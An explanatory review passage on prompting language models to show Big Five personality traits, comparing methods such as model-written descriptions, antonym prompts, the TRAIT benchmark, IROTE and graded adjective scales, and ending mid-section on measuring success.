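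In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared descriptions with a prompt containing a single adjective. They tested four open models, using about 90 open-ended questions for each trait. ChatGPT rated how strongly each answer expressed the requested end of the trait, from 1 to 5. The researchers added the average ratings for the high and low ends, so a perfect score is 10. The table shows how much better or worse the description did than the adjective.

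| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +2.90 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.46 | −1.87 | +0.47 | −1.71 | +0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.70 | −1.80 | +0.18 | −1.63 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +2.59 | +0.98 | +1.79 | −1.04 | +0.40 |

The description improved control of openness on every model, which would make sense if a single word for this trait is ambiguous and a description clarifies it. It didn't improve control of agreeableness on any model, and on Qwen and Mistral it made control of both agreeableness and conscientiousness considerably worse, so a longer prompt is not a safe default.

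In this study, five people ranked the answers that five methods produced to 200 questions, 20 for each end of each trait. The description's average rank was 2.32 and the adjective's was 2.79, where lower is better. The description did clearly better on openness (2.13 against 3.25) and neuroticism (2.28 against 3.15), and slightly worse on agreeableness. With 20 texts per condition, the study avoids the main weakness of the vignette test and gives better evidence of an advantage on those two traits. However, it compares the description with only one adjective, and the ranks combine the high and low ends.

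Results on commercial models have been worse. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) adapted P² to a questionnaire with 16 narrower traits and tested it on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its description for the trait "complexity" starts with "You have a complex and nuanced understanding of the world." With these descriptions, the target trait's score fell for three of the 16 traits on GPT-4o, ten on Gemini and eleven on Claude. Claude's warmth score, for example, dropped from 4.90 to 2.30 when a description of a warm person came before the questions.

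Chittem and colleagues conclude that a method designed for five broad traits doesn't extend to a finer set, but their figures for Claude suggest a different explanation. Adding the reported changes to Claude's default scores puts nearly every target trait between 2.2 and 3.2, whether it started at 4.90, like warmth, or at 1.10, like emotionality. If the descriptions were merely too crude for narrow traits, the scores should have moved by different amounts and in different directions. It looks more like Claude gave neutral or contradictory answers once it had to fill in a questionnaire in character. The same three models followed graded prompts with adjectives well, although the questions were worded differently. The study didn't test prompts that only named the trait, so it doesn't show whether a shorter prompt would have worked better.

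The newest models may also not need a description. P² helped GPT-3.5 most on neuroticism, but in the conversations Nagao and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2, six adjectives were enough for the maximum rating on that trait. Nobody has compared the two kinds of prompt on GPT-5.2, but a description could hardly improve on scores that are already at the maximum.

### Whose words, and how many

Whether or not a model's own wording suits it best, a description can work without it. Deng and colleagues used descriptions written by ChatGPT rather than by the models they tested, and Llama 3 still gained more than two points on openness and neuroticism. And Alpaca's own wording didn't help it much. Cho and Cheong wrote their own prompts, which define the trait, describe typical behaviour and ask for an intensity of 100 out of 100. Their simplest version beat the P² description on all five traits, by 0.84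 on openness but by only 0.06 on neuroticism. GPT-3.5 also responded about as well to descriptions that GPT-4 had paraphrased, though it scored slightly lower on some traits and higher on neuroticism.

The best evidence for using a model's own wording comes from another field. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), four models each had a prompt of advice distilled from reasoning on programming problems. A model's own prompt raised its results by 3.5 points on average, while prompts from the other models raised them by 1.3. The model's own prompt had the advantage in all four kinds of task. But this advice may help because it addresses the particular mistakes a model makes, which a description of an extravert does not do.

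A personality description written by a model can also fail to produce that personality in the same model. *The Quine Test* (2026) had models describe themselves and then measured their profiles with the description in the prompt. Longer self-descriptions moved a model further from its default profile, although an accurate description should have left the profile unchanged. Telling the models that their text would drive another system made almost no difference. Because the models described themselves and not a requested character, the result is only indirect evidence about P². It does suggest that models aren't especially good at writing text that will make them behave as described.

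Two recent papers suggest that concrete detail explains P²'s gains better than length does, although neither measured how far a prompt shifts a chosen trait. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) varied descriptions of invented people from 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 2,000 while keeping their core attributes the same. The distances between these characters in the models' internal representations stayed fairly stable. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), which added facts to its profiles, reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring the personality scores of simulated people closer to the human distribution.

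Cho and Cheong found that Alpaca scored higher on every trait when given a short general description than when given one that covered the trait's narrower facets. Short prompts also worked better on Mistral and Phi-4 when Cho and Cheong asked for whole personality profiles. They suggest that many models have trouble making full use of long, detailed descriptions.

Letting the model choose the details also adds its biases to the description. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million fictional people with six open models and varied how much of each profile the model wrote. Profiles became more positive and subjective as the model wrote more of each one. When the researchers used the profiles to simulate the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, those based only on census data came closest to the real result, while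 the free-form descriptions produced a Democratic win in every state.

A similar tendency could soften a description of an unpleasant or unhappy character. GPT-3.5's positively neurotic text in the vignette study may be an example. Its narrator is anxious about the unanswered email and tempted to bombard the friend with messages, but resists and finds other things to do. After a few days, the narrator considers sending a gentle reminder. A developer who wants a properly neurotic character, for example to train counsellors, should read the model's description first and probably rewrite parts of it.

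## Prompting for the low end of a trait with antonyms

The prompts so far all asked for more of a trait. A developer may also want less of one, for example a reserved assistant for a library or a rude customer for training shop staff. The earlier wording doesn't help much here, because the trait names and the adjectives that Jiang and colleagues took from psychology all describe the high end. The low end often lacks a good name. "Introverted" and "calm" work for low extraversion and low neuroticism, but English has no everyday word for someone low in openness, and "disagreeable" mostly means unpleasant. The size of the change also varies by trait, since current models are close to low neuroticism by default but far from low agreeableness.

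### "Not talkative", "quiet" or "silent"

A prompt can describe the low end of a trait by negating an adjective, as in "You are not talkative", or by using an antonym. P² has a language model supply the antonym, which might be "quiet" or "reserved". The developer can also take it from pairs that psychologists fixed in advance, where the opposite of "talkative" is "silent".

Negation is the vaguest of these. Someone of average talkativeness isn't talkative, so any score up to about 3 on a five-point scale would satisfy "not talkative", whereas "silent" suggests a score near 1. Negation would therefore be a weaker request even if models handled the word "not" perfectly.

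Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent open and closed models gave the same answer with and without a negation in 37 to 71% of cases. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain may still answer "Madrid". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that negation shifts models' internal preferences in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. When negation does work, according to Yoon and colleagues, the model suppresses the original answer and promotes another answer it favours from the same category, such as "Paris". If something similar happens with personality, "not talkative" would leave the model's own preferences to determine what replaces talkativeness, and those probably favour a polite assistant.

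A model is more likely to break a prohibition when it was already likely to do the forbidden thing. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer and forbade a particular word, and sampled 16 answers to each. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The instruction made the forbidden word more probable in 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. "You are not kind" may be similarly hard to follow, because an assistant is kind by default.

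Other small models have done better. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two of them play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using five related ones, in Italian. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 91.2% of its descriptions. The larger gpt-oss-20b did so in 97.4% when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it didn't. Without the list of forbidden words, at most about a third of the descriptions would have passed, so the instruction worked.

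However, a forbidden word is easy to check for, whereas "not talkative" applies to the manner of a whole reply. None of these experiments used a personality prompt, so they support antonyms over negation only indirectly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation used a prefix or the word "not". So "unkind" and "not kind" may have different effects, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

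Psychologists have already checked that both words in a fixed pair belong to the same trait, and the pairs stay the same from one model to the next. Prompts built from such pairs worked at the low end as well as the high end on GPT-4.1 and the other models that Fitz and colleagues tested. A developer who asks the model for an antonym instead needs no list and can use any adjective, but has to check the model's answer.

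### From antonyms to a description

P² changes only one step for the low end. Jiang and colleagues have a language model produce antonyms of the psychologists' adjectives and use those as the keyword prompt. The target model then writes a description from it, as it would for the high end. They don't list the antonyms they used, so this example for conscientiousness is an illustration:

- **Original adjectives:** efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, thorough
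- **Keyword prompt:** "You are inefficient, disorganized, impulsive, unreliable, irresponsible, and careless."
- **Description prompt:** "You are a disorganized person who rarely plans ahead. You forget what you have promised, and you leave a job half done when it starts to bore you."

Most adjectives have several opposites, and they don't all describe the same kind of person. "Lazy" and "irresponsible" both describe low conscientiousness, but a lazy employee may keep every promise that takes little effort, and an irresponsible one may work hard at the wrong things. On the questionnaire, "lazy" predicts agreement with "Waste my time" but doesn't clearly predict disagreement with "Keep my promises". If the antonyms all concern one aspect of the trait, the description will cover only that aspect.

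Some antonyms add a moral judgement. People low in agreeableness include blunt, sceptical and competitive people who wish nobody any harm. "Unkind" doesn't describe most of them, and using it turns the prompt into a request for a bad person. A fixed list of antonyms doesn't necessarily avoid this, since "unkind" is the obvious opposite of "kind" to a psychologist too. Antonyms for neuroticism, such as "calm" and "stable", have the reverse problem. They are compliments, and they hardly distinguish the requested character from an ordinary assistant.

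### What readers recognised

Jiang and colleagues publish questionnaire tables only for positive induction, so the tables don't show how far P² can lower a score on purpose. The descriptions for the other four traits did lower GPT-3.5's neuroticism as a side effect, from 3.12 to between 1.58 and 2.12. The evidence for deliberate negative induction comes from the vignette study. The table gives the share of readers who recognised that a text showed less of the trait than the neutral one.

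| Trait | Searched words | P² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.53 | 0.90 | +0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.45 | +0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.82 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.66 | 0.84 | +0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |

P² did at least as well at the low end as at the high end. Readers recognised low openness, extraversion and neuroticism more often than high, and low agreeableness almost as often. The exception was low conscientiousness, which they recognised at a rate of 0.45, indistinguishable from guessing with 50 readers.

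The advantage over the searched words is also clearer than it was for positive induction. The same test of two proportions gives a z of 4.1 for openness and 2.1 for agreeableness, both above 1.96. But with one text per condition and the variation between texts assumed earlier (τ = 0.15), the z for openness drops to 1.6. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't explain how their search found words for the low end.

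The conscientiousness scenario was a strange smell at the office that could be a gas leak. With the low-conscientiousness prompt, the model wrote a narrator who feels afraid and confused, takes a few deep breaths and tries to find the source. If that fails, the narrator would call the maintenance team or the fire department. The narrator would also warn colleagues, advise them to evacuate, and leave the building too, and promises to "take responsibility for my own safety". The high-conscientiousness text describes much the same plan in a more confident tone but never mentions leaving. Judging by actions alone, a reader could reasonably pick the low-conscientiousness narrator as the more careful one.

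Jiang and colleagues also quote a different low-conscientiousness reply, in which the narrator is tempted to ignore the situation and carry on working. So GPT-3.5 could give a careless answer to this question, and the success rate might have been much higher if readers had judged that reply.

The low-agreeableness text has a milder version of the same problem. Its narrator feels angry and betrayed about the painted bedroom and demands that the housemate repaint it, but then plans to discuss these feelings "in a respectful and non-confrontational manner". Most readers still recognised the trait, presumably because the anger comes first and the narrator softens only near the end.

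### The TRAIT benchmark

One scenario per trait is too few to tell a weak prompt from an unsuitable situation. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a much larger test called TRAIT. It covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism, and psychopathy (here, a mixture of impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and low empathy). They started with 71 statements from two human questionnaires and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions. GPT-4 then used a large database of common-sense events to write five everyday situations for each description, in which somebody asks for advice.

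The result is 8,000 questions, 1,000 for each trait. Every question has four possible answers, two typical of a person high in the trait and two typical of a person low in it. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model selects a "high" answer. Two people with psychology training sorted the answers from 200 questions into high and low, and agreed with the intended labels 97.5% of the time.

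Lee and colleagues then prompted four models to be high or low in each trait, adding an explanation of the trait. They didn't use antonyms, only the word "low". These are the scores when the prompt asked for the low end, where 0 would be complete success:

| Trait | GPT-4, no personality prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 58.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 6.6 | 53.6 |
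| Conscientiousness | 92.6 | 6.1 | 31.3 | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| Extraversion | 35.3 | 3.2 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 85.5 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 35.3 |
| Neuroticism | 24.4 | 3.2 | 30.9 | 14.6 | 10.7 |

GPT-4 gave almost no agreeable answers when asked for low agreeableness, although it gave them on most questions by default. Conscientiousness was the hardest trait to lower in every model except Llama 2, where openness was harder. The weak result for conscientiousness in the vignette study therefore wasn't just a chance result from one text.

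Choosing a disagreeable answer is easier than writing one, though, because the answer can be mild. In one TRAIT situation, the user wants a gift idea for a friend who has had a baby, and the disagreeable advice is to get a simple stuffed toy and not overthink it.

Across high and low levels of all eight traits, prompting succeeded on 85.2% of questions. Lee and colleagues highlight that prompting could not properly bring out high psychopathy, which averaged 79.8, against 85.6 for high levels in general. They suggest that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms that safety training targets. High neuroticism averaged even lower, at 72.3.

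The scores behind the psychopathy average don't fit that explanation very well. GPT-3.5 scored 98.9, while GPT-4 scored 37.3, 80.0 and 99.7 with three prompt templates, so its score depended heavily on the wording. Even the lowest of these is far above the 0.3 it scored without a personality prompt. The TRAIT results show that psychopathy was harder to induce reliably than most traits, but they don't show that GPT-4 was incapable of it.

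TRAIT also shows that a model can interpret "low agreeableness" too broadly. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 chose the psychopathic answer on 81.3% of the psychopathy questions and the Machiavellian answer on 83.0% of the Machiavellianism questions, compared with about 10% and 22% without a prompt. In people, the correlation between agreeableness and psychopathy is only −0.24, so plenty of disagreeable people have little psychopathy. The model seems to have treated low agreeableness as wickedness, even though the prompt contained no word like "unkind".

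### Villains and malicious survey respondents

Writing an unpleasant character is a tougher test than choosing from four answers. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model looked for places where the portrayal didn't fit the character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

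S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, M the largest of them and T the number of turns the character speaks. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good people to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came at the step to selfish characters, and it was about the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the role.

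The typical failure was crudeness. In one scene, two scheming rulers are supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving, while GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the study, wrote a battle of wits. Claude's version is disagreeable, so it might count as a success on a personality questionnaire, but it lacks the manipulation the character required.

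Yi and colleagues attribute the villains' lower scores to safety training, but their comparison can't establish that. Manipulators may be harder to write than heroes. The scoring formula also adds 0.15 points for every turn, so a character with four fewer turns and the same errors scores 0.6 points lower, which is about the whole gap between paragons and villains. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 also played villains worse than any Claude model did, although the paper describes the Claude models as the ones with especially strong safety training.

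Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the cause in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. They had models answer social surveys as particular people and compared the answers with those of real respondents. For three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they rewrote each persona to be antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm. This made the answers less benevolent in some areas, such as optimism about fairness. But the malicious personas never scored below the average real person on helping others, avoiding harm or giving socially approved answers.

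This limit is striking because these characters should have been far below average. Separately, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction training, which made ordinary survey answers more benevolent at four of the five model sizes. They didn't repeat the malicious test on the versions without instruction training, so the link between training and this limit is an inference.

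### Why the low end sometimes fails

The scenario itself probably explains much of the result for the gas leak, where P² and the searched words both ended up near chance. P² worked well in the other four situations. Even a lazy and disorganised person tends to leave a building that may be filling with gas, whereas a report due tomorrow and an invitation for tonight would give a careless character much more opportunity to be careless. The choice of antonyms may also have mattered, since "lazy" suggests leaving without telling anyone and "irresponsible" suggests staying at the desk. We can't check this without the list that Jiang and colleagues used.

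Neither explanation works for TRAIT, which has 1,000 conscientiousness questions and used no antonyms. Training is a more plausible cause, because TRAIT's questions are requests for advice, and giving organised, thorough advice is close to what developers train an assistant to do. But GPT-4 followed the instruction almost completely, so a capable model can overcome this tendency.

Low agreeableness was one of the easier of the five low ends to induce in both the vignette study and TRAIT, even though training toward harmless behaviour should make it the hardest. Resistance appears mainly when the character has to deceive, exploit or accept harm to others, and much less when it only has to be blunt or annoyed. A developer who needs a model to play a difficult customer might therefore do better with "blunt, sceptical and impatient" than with "unkind and selfish", although nobody has compared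 the two on the same model.

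## Chained prompts and reasoning before the answer

The original name of P², "chain prompting", is easy to confuse with chain-of-thought prompting, where a model reasons its way to an answer. P² also works in stages, but they produce a prompt containing a personality description, which the model can then use to answer every question straight away. A model can also reason about its assigned character before each reply, for example by considering how an anxious person would take the user's message. This in-character reasoning is closer to chain-of-thought prompting than to P².

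| Method | From input to output | Done once | Repeated for every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | question → reasoning steps → answer | nothing | reasoning steps, answer |
| P² | adjectives → description; then description + question → answer | description | answer |
| In-character reasoning | character prompt + message → thoughts about the character → reply | character prompt | thoughts, reply |

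The two methods differ in how much extra text the model has to write. Suppose a description has 60 tokens and the thoughts before a reply have 400 (both figures are invented). Over 1,000 replies, P² makes the model write 60 extra tokens in total, although it has to read the description each time. In-character reasoning makes it write 400,000, and the user waits for 400 of them before each reply. A developer can also combine the two. A reasoning model, which is trained to think in text before answering, will still do so when its prompt contains a P² description.

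### The missing control in P²

Jiang and colleagues compared the description with the naive prompt, the searched words and no personality prompt. In the 2022 version of the paper, the description beat the searched words on every trait, by 0.09 to 0.46 points. But the naive prompt was the only one designed by a person, so none of these comparisons can separate the effect of having a model write the description from the effects of its length and content.

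The missing control is a human-written description with the same length and content as the model's. One could list the behaviours in the model's description, such as starting conversations easily, and ask a writer who hasn't seen the text to turn the list into the same number of sentences. If both descriptions produced the same scores, the model's authorship would add nothing, and the chain would just be a convenient way to get a detailed prompt. Descriptions that other language models wrote or paraphrased have worked, which suggests that authorship doesn't matter, but they can't replace a human-written one.

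Two more conditions would test the steps of the chain. Scoring the keyword prompt alone would show what the description adds to the adjectives. Asking the model to describe "an extraversive person" without giving it any adjectives would show whether the psychologists' adjectives matter when the model writes the description. Each condition would need several descriptions per trait.

### IROTE: testing and rewriting the description

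P² uses the first description that the model writes. *IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) has the model test and rewrite its text several times. The text is a "self-reflection", a few first-person statements with examples of behaviour. One line for neuroticism reads "I struggle to stay calm, e.g.: Big events keep me awake at night." The finished reflection, meant to be at most 50 words long, goes in front of every task, like a P² description.

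IROTE looks for the reflection e that maximises the sum of two quantities:

TC(e, E) + β · I(v; y | x)

Here E is the collection of candidate reflections, v is the trait, x is a task, y is the model's response to it, and β is a weight, which Bai and colleagues set to 1. The second quantity, "evocativeness", is the mutual information between the trait and the response, which measures how much the response reveals about the trait. The first is "compactness":

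TC(e, E) = I(e; e₁) + I(e; e₂) + … + I(e; eₖ) − I(e; E)

This rewards a reflection for what it shares with each of the k candidates, then subtracts what it shares with the collection as a whole. If ten candidates for extraversion all mention crowds and only one mentions karaoke, then roughly, keeping the crowds adds ten to the sum and loses one in the subtraction. Keeping the karaoke adds one and loses one, so it makes the reflection longer without raising its score.

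Neither quantity can be calculated exactly, so IROTE approximates them in a loop:

1. GPT-4o writes ten candidate reflections for the trait.
2. The target model produces three behaviours that would fit each candidate. It then condenses the material into shorter versions and keeps the one with the best compactness score.
3. With this version in its prompt, the model answers a set of training questions, six times each. An evaluator scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
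4. The model receives the reflections with their scores and writes new candidates. The one with the best evocativeness score goes back to step 2.

The loop runs five times. The evocativeness score is an average over the N training questions,

R(e) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, e) · log q(v | yᵢⱼ, xᵢ)

where p is the probability of the model's jth answer to question i, and q is the evaluator's estimate that the answer shows the trait. The logarithm makes failures expensive. Two equally likely answers with q = 0.5 contribute −0.69 each before weighting, −1.39 together. One answer with 0.9 and one with 0.1 have the same average q but contribute −2.41. The score therefore favours a reflection that works fairly well on every question over one that works brilliantly on half of them.

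In practice, IROTE only approximates its formulas, because GPT-4o doesn't provide the probabilities they require. Bai and colleagues explain in the extended version of 2025 that they instead ask the model to rate from 0 to 10 how likely one text is given another, and average the ratings from three differently worded requests. These ratings may rank reflections sensibly, but they aren't probabilities. The extended version also shows that the rewriting prompt includes the instruction to "think step by step", so IROTE uses chain-of-thought prompting to build the prompt but doesn't need it when the model later replies.

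IROTE needs training questions, an evaluator and many more requests than a single self-written description. If the training questions for extraversion were only the eight extraversion items of the BFI, step 3 alone would take 240 answers over five rounds, whereas P² needs one request. The reflections also aren't entirely the target model's own words, because GPT-4o writes the first drafts even when the target is a different model.

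Bai and colleagues tested IROTE on Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. Besides the Big Five, they covered ten human values and five moral concerns, with eight tests in all. They compared it with no prompt and with five other methods:

- **Similarity** adds the example dialogues closest in meaning to the current question.
- **ICDPO** generates several answers and selects the one that examples of the trait make most probable relative to having no examples.
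- **PICLe** selects statements that a copy of the model trained on the trait finds more likely than the original does.
- **Anthology** puts an invented life story in the prompt.
- **EvoPrompt** recombines and mutates prompts over several rounds and keeps the best.

EvoPrompt is the most informative comparison because it used the same starting drafts, number of rounds and evaluator as IROTE. Across all eight tests, IROTE averaged 80 out of 100 on Qwen, 79 on Mistral and 78 on GPT-4o. EvoPrompt averaged 78, 74 and 77, and the models without a prompt averaged about 60, 61 and 57.

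Two tests covered the Big Five. One was the BFI-2 questionnaire, rescaled to 10 points. In the other, the model wrote 100 short stories that had to include certain words, and GPT-4o rated the trait expressed in them on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Test | No prompt | Anthology | EvoPrompt | IROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BFI-2 | 6.78 | 8.29 | 8.47 | 8.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stories | 3.11 | 3.85 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
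| Mistral 7B | BFI-2 | 6.22 | 6.95 | 7.97 | 8.01 |
| Mistral 7B | Stories | 3.68 | 4.12 | 4.27 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o | BFI-2 | 6.94 | 8.41 | 8.48 | 8.54 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 3.56 | 4.13 | 4.59 | 4.63 |

The stories are better evidence than the BFI-2 scores, which may partly reflect familiar wording because IROTE trained its reflections on the BFI. Writing a story that must include a few given words is a very different task, and IROTE scored highest on it with all three models. But its lead over EvoPrompt was only 0.04 to 0.18 points, and the results table gives no standard errors. GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts and judged the stories, so it may have given higher scores to stories that matched its own portrayal of extraverts.

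P² was not among the baselines, so these results don't show that IROTE beats it. They also don't show how much the repetition contributes to the Big Five scores. The closest evidence is a ten-round run on moral concerns with Qwen, in which scores rose steadily and then levelled off.

The extended version also tested reflections of different lengths, which is relevant to the missing control. On Qwen, ten-word reflections raised the BFI-2 score by 24% and the story score by 28%. The gains were 23% and 35% with 50 words, and 25% and 33% with 150 words. (The story scores in the table imply a larger gain of 40% for the 50-word reflection.) If ten well-chosen words produce most of the effect, length probably isn't the main reason that descriptions work better than a bare trait name. The choice of words may matter more, and a person could also choose them.

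### Reasoning before a role-play reply

However the prompt was written, a model can also reason before it replies. This might help it work out what an introvert would do at a party, or it might make the introvert sound too analytical. In the largest test, *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) ran 17 models on six role-play benchmarks, once with a direct answer and once with chain-of-thought reasoning. They report that reasoning tended to hurt performance on four benchmarks and improve it on two.

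Averaging their published scores over the 17 models shows how large the effects were. For benchmarks with several parts, the table includes only the parts named.

| Benchmark and task | Measure | Direct | With reasoning | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR: identify a character's motive | % correct | 52.5 | 42.8 | 16 |
| SocialBench: recognise a character's style (English) | % correct | 69.6 | 62.2 | 13 |
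| HPD: reply as Harry Potter (English) | word overlap | 12.7 | 10.5 | 12 |
| CharacterEval: reply in character (Chinese) | model's rating | 2.53 | 2.52 | 10 |
| InCharacter: Big Five interview (English) | match with character | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11 |
| InCharacter: Big Five interview (Chinese) | match with character | 0.57 | 0.63 | 5 |
| RoleBench: answer as a given role (English) | word overlap | 19.5 | 22.8 | 1 |

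Reasoning caused a large drop in CroSS-MR scores, and nearly every model was affected. The average on CharacterEval barely changed, so it is hard to count it as a benchmark where reasoning hurts. InCharacter is the most relevant to trait expression because the model answers BFI interview questions in character. Reasoning improved the match in Chinese but not in English, so the result is too mixed to support a general claim in either direction.

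The effect of reasoning also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the SocialBench-style questions, reasoning raised Gemma 2 27B's score from 58.0% to 82.7% and lowered Ministral 8B's from 84.7% to 48.7%.

To explain the losses, Feng and colleagues examined 50 cases per benchmark in which Qwen2.5 7B did worse with reasoning. They blame "attention diversion", where the model has to reason and play a role at once, and "linguistic style drift", where the formal tone of the reasoning carries over into the reply. Style drift may explain losses on written replies, but it can't explain the drop on CroSS-MR, where the model only chooses an option and style doesn't affect the score. The researchers examined only failures, so their analysis doesn't show how often the same problems occur in successful replies.

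The paper's opening example suggests how much depends on taste. GPT-4 Turbo plays the film pirate Jack Sparrow and is told that his boat is gone. Without reasoning first, it replies that the boat is only "temporarily misplaced", but after reasoning, it has Sparrow plan to steal the boat back. The paper presents the direct answer as the better one, though plenty of readers would accept either as Sparrow.

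Feng and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play. In one of the closer comparisons, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored lower than the original on CroSS-MR (51.9% against 65.2%) and CharacterEval (2.63 against 2.90), but higher on the English style questions (87.8% against 63.7%). These mixed results are a reason to be cautious with reasoning models, but not to rule them out. The models in the study also date from early 2025 or before.

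*FURINA* (2025), a later role-play benchmark, reports more favourable performance results. It tests the Qwen3 models with and without thinking, which separates the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. Reasoning improved role-play, but every Qwen3 model also made more false statements about both well-known and invented characters. For invented characters, these false statements increased sharply in the 8B and 32B models. This is a concern for personality prompts because the prompt is the model's only source of information about an invented character. The trade-off varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on had the benchmark's best balance of performance and reliability.

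There is little evidence that reasoning helps models match an assigned personality on plain questionnaires. In *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) had language models answer as ten invented characters on a 50-item Big Five test and a Myers-Briggs test, which is popular but has little scientific standing. The researchers averaged 16 measures of how well the answers matched the assigned personality, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.78, and the reasoning models o3-mini and o1 scored 0.78 and 0.79.

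In some runs the model also had to justify each answer after giving its rating. This raised the score of GPT-4o-mini from 0.63 to 0.70, but lowered GPT-4o from 0.78 to 0.72, o3-mini from 0.78 to 0.74 and o1 from 0.79 to 0.78. These runs don't test chain-of-thought prompting, because a justification given after the rating could only affect later questions, by staying in the conversation. The differences are also small compared with the spread between the 16 measures, which was 0.12 to 0.22.

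Most of these experiments added general-purpose reasoning to a role. *Thinking in Character* (2025) argues that reasoning methods built for logical and factual tasks suit role-play badly, and trains models to reason in a way that fits the role. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest having a historical figure reason only with the knowledge and biases of their time. A prompt could ask for reasoning in character without training, for instance by telling the model to think as the anxious person it is playing before it replies. None of these studies tests that instruction with a Big Five description, so a developer who wants to try it should compare it with direct replies on the same model and check that any improvement is worth the extra tokens and delay.

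## Setting the strength of a trait and combining several traits

Few developers want a chatbot that is as extraverted as possible. An assistant for hotel guests should probably be sociable without being exhausting, and also reliable and calm. P² can't specify such a personality, because each of its descriptions targets one end of one trait. Other prompts set the degree of a trait with a number or with words such as "a bit" and "extremely", and some set all five traits at once.

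### Nine levels of a trait

The most thorough method comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. They posted it as a preprint in 2023, and the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Their 104 adjectives form 52 pairs, each with one word for the low end of a trait and one for the high end. Extraversion has nine pairs and openness has twelve. Degree words turn each pair into nine levels:

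| Level | Wording for the pair "silent" and "talkative" |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

A prompt applies the same degree word to every adjective for the trait and adds a short biography. It opens with "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description:". With the seven pairs from the paper's own extraversion examples and a shortened biography, the lowest, middle and highest levels continue like this:

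- **Level 1:** "I like to garden. I like photography. I'm extremely introverted, extremely unenergetic, extremely silent, extremely timid, extremely inactive, extremely unassertive, and extremely unadventurous."
- **Level 5:** "I like to garden. I like photography. I'm neither introverted nor extraverted, neither unenergetic nor energetic, neither silent nor talkative, neither timid nor bold, neither inactive nor active, neither unassertive nor assertive, and neither unadventurous nor adventurous."
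- **Level 9:** "I like to garden. I like photography. I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative, extremely bold, extremely active, extremely assertive, and extremely adventurous."

Level 5 isn't the same as leaving the trait out, because a model's default profile is often far from the middle.

After the description, the researchers present a single questionnaire item and ask the model to rate how accurately the item describes it. They count the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Each item is a separate request, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

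The biographies come from an existing collection of dialogues and contain everyday details, such as a favourite holiday. Using 50 of them gives 50 scores for each level of a trait, so the researchers can see whether a level has the same effect on different characters. Five traits at nine levels with 50 biographies make 2,250 prompts. For each prompt, a model answers all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, so each model gives 675,000 answers.

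### Correct order, narrow range

Serapio-García and colleagues tested twelve models and measured success in two ways. One is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the requested level x and the questionnaire score y. It replaces the values with their ranks, R(x) and R(y), and then correlates the ranks:

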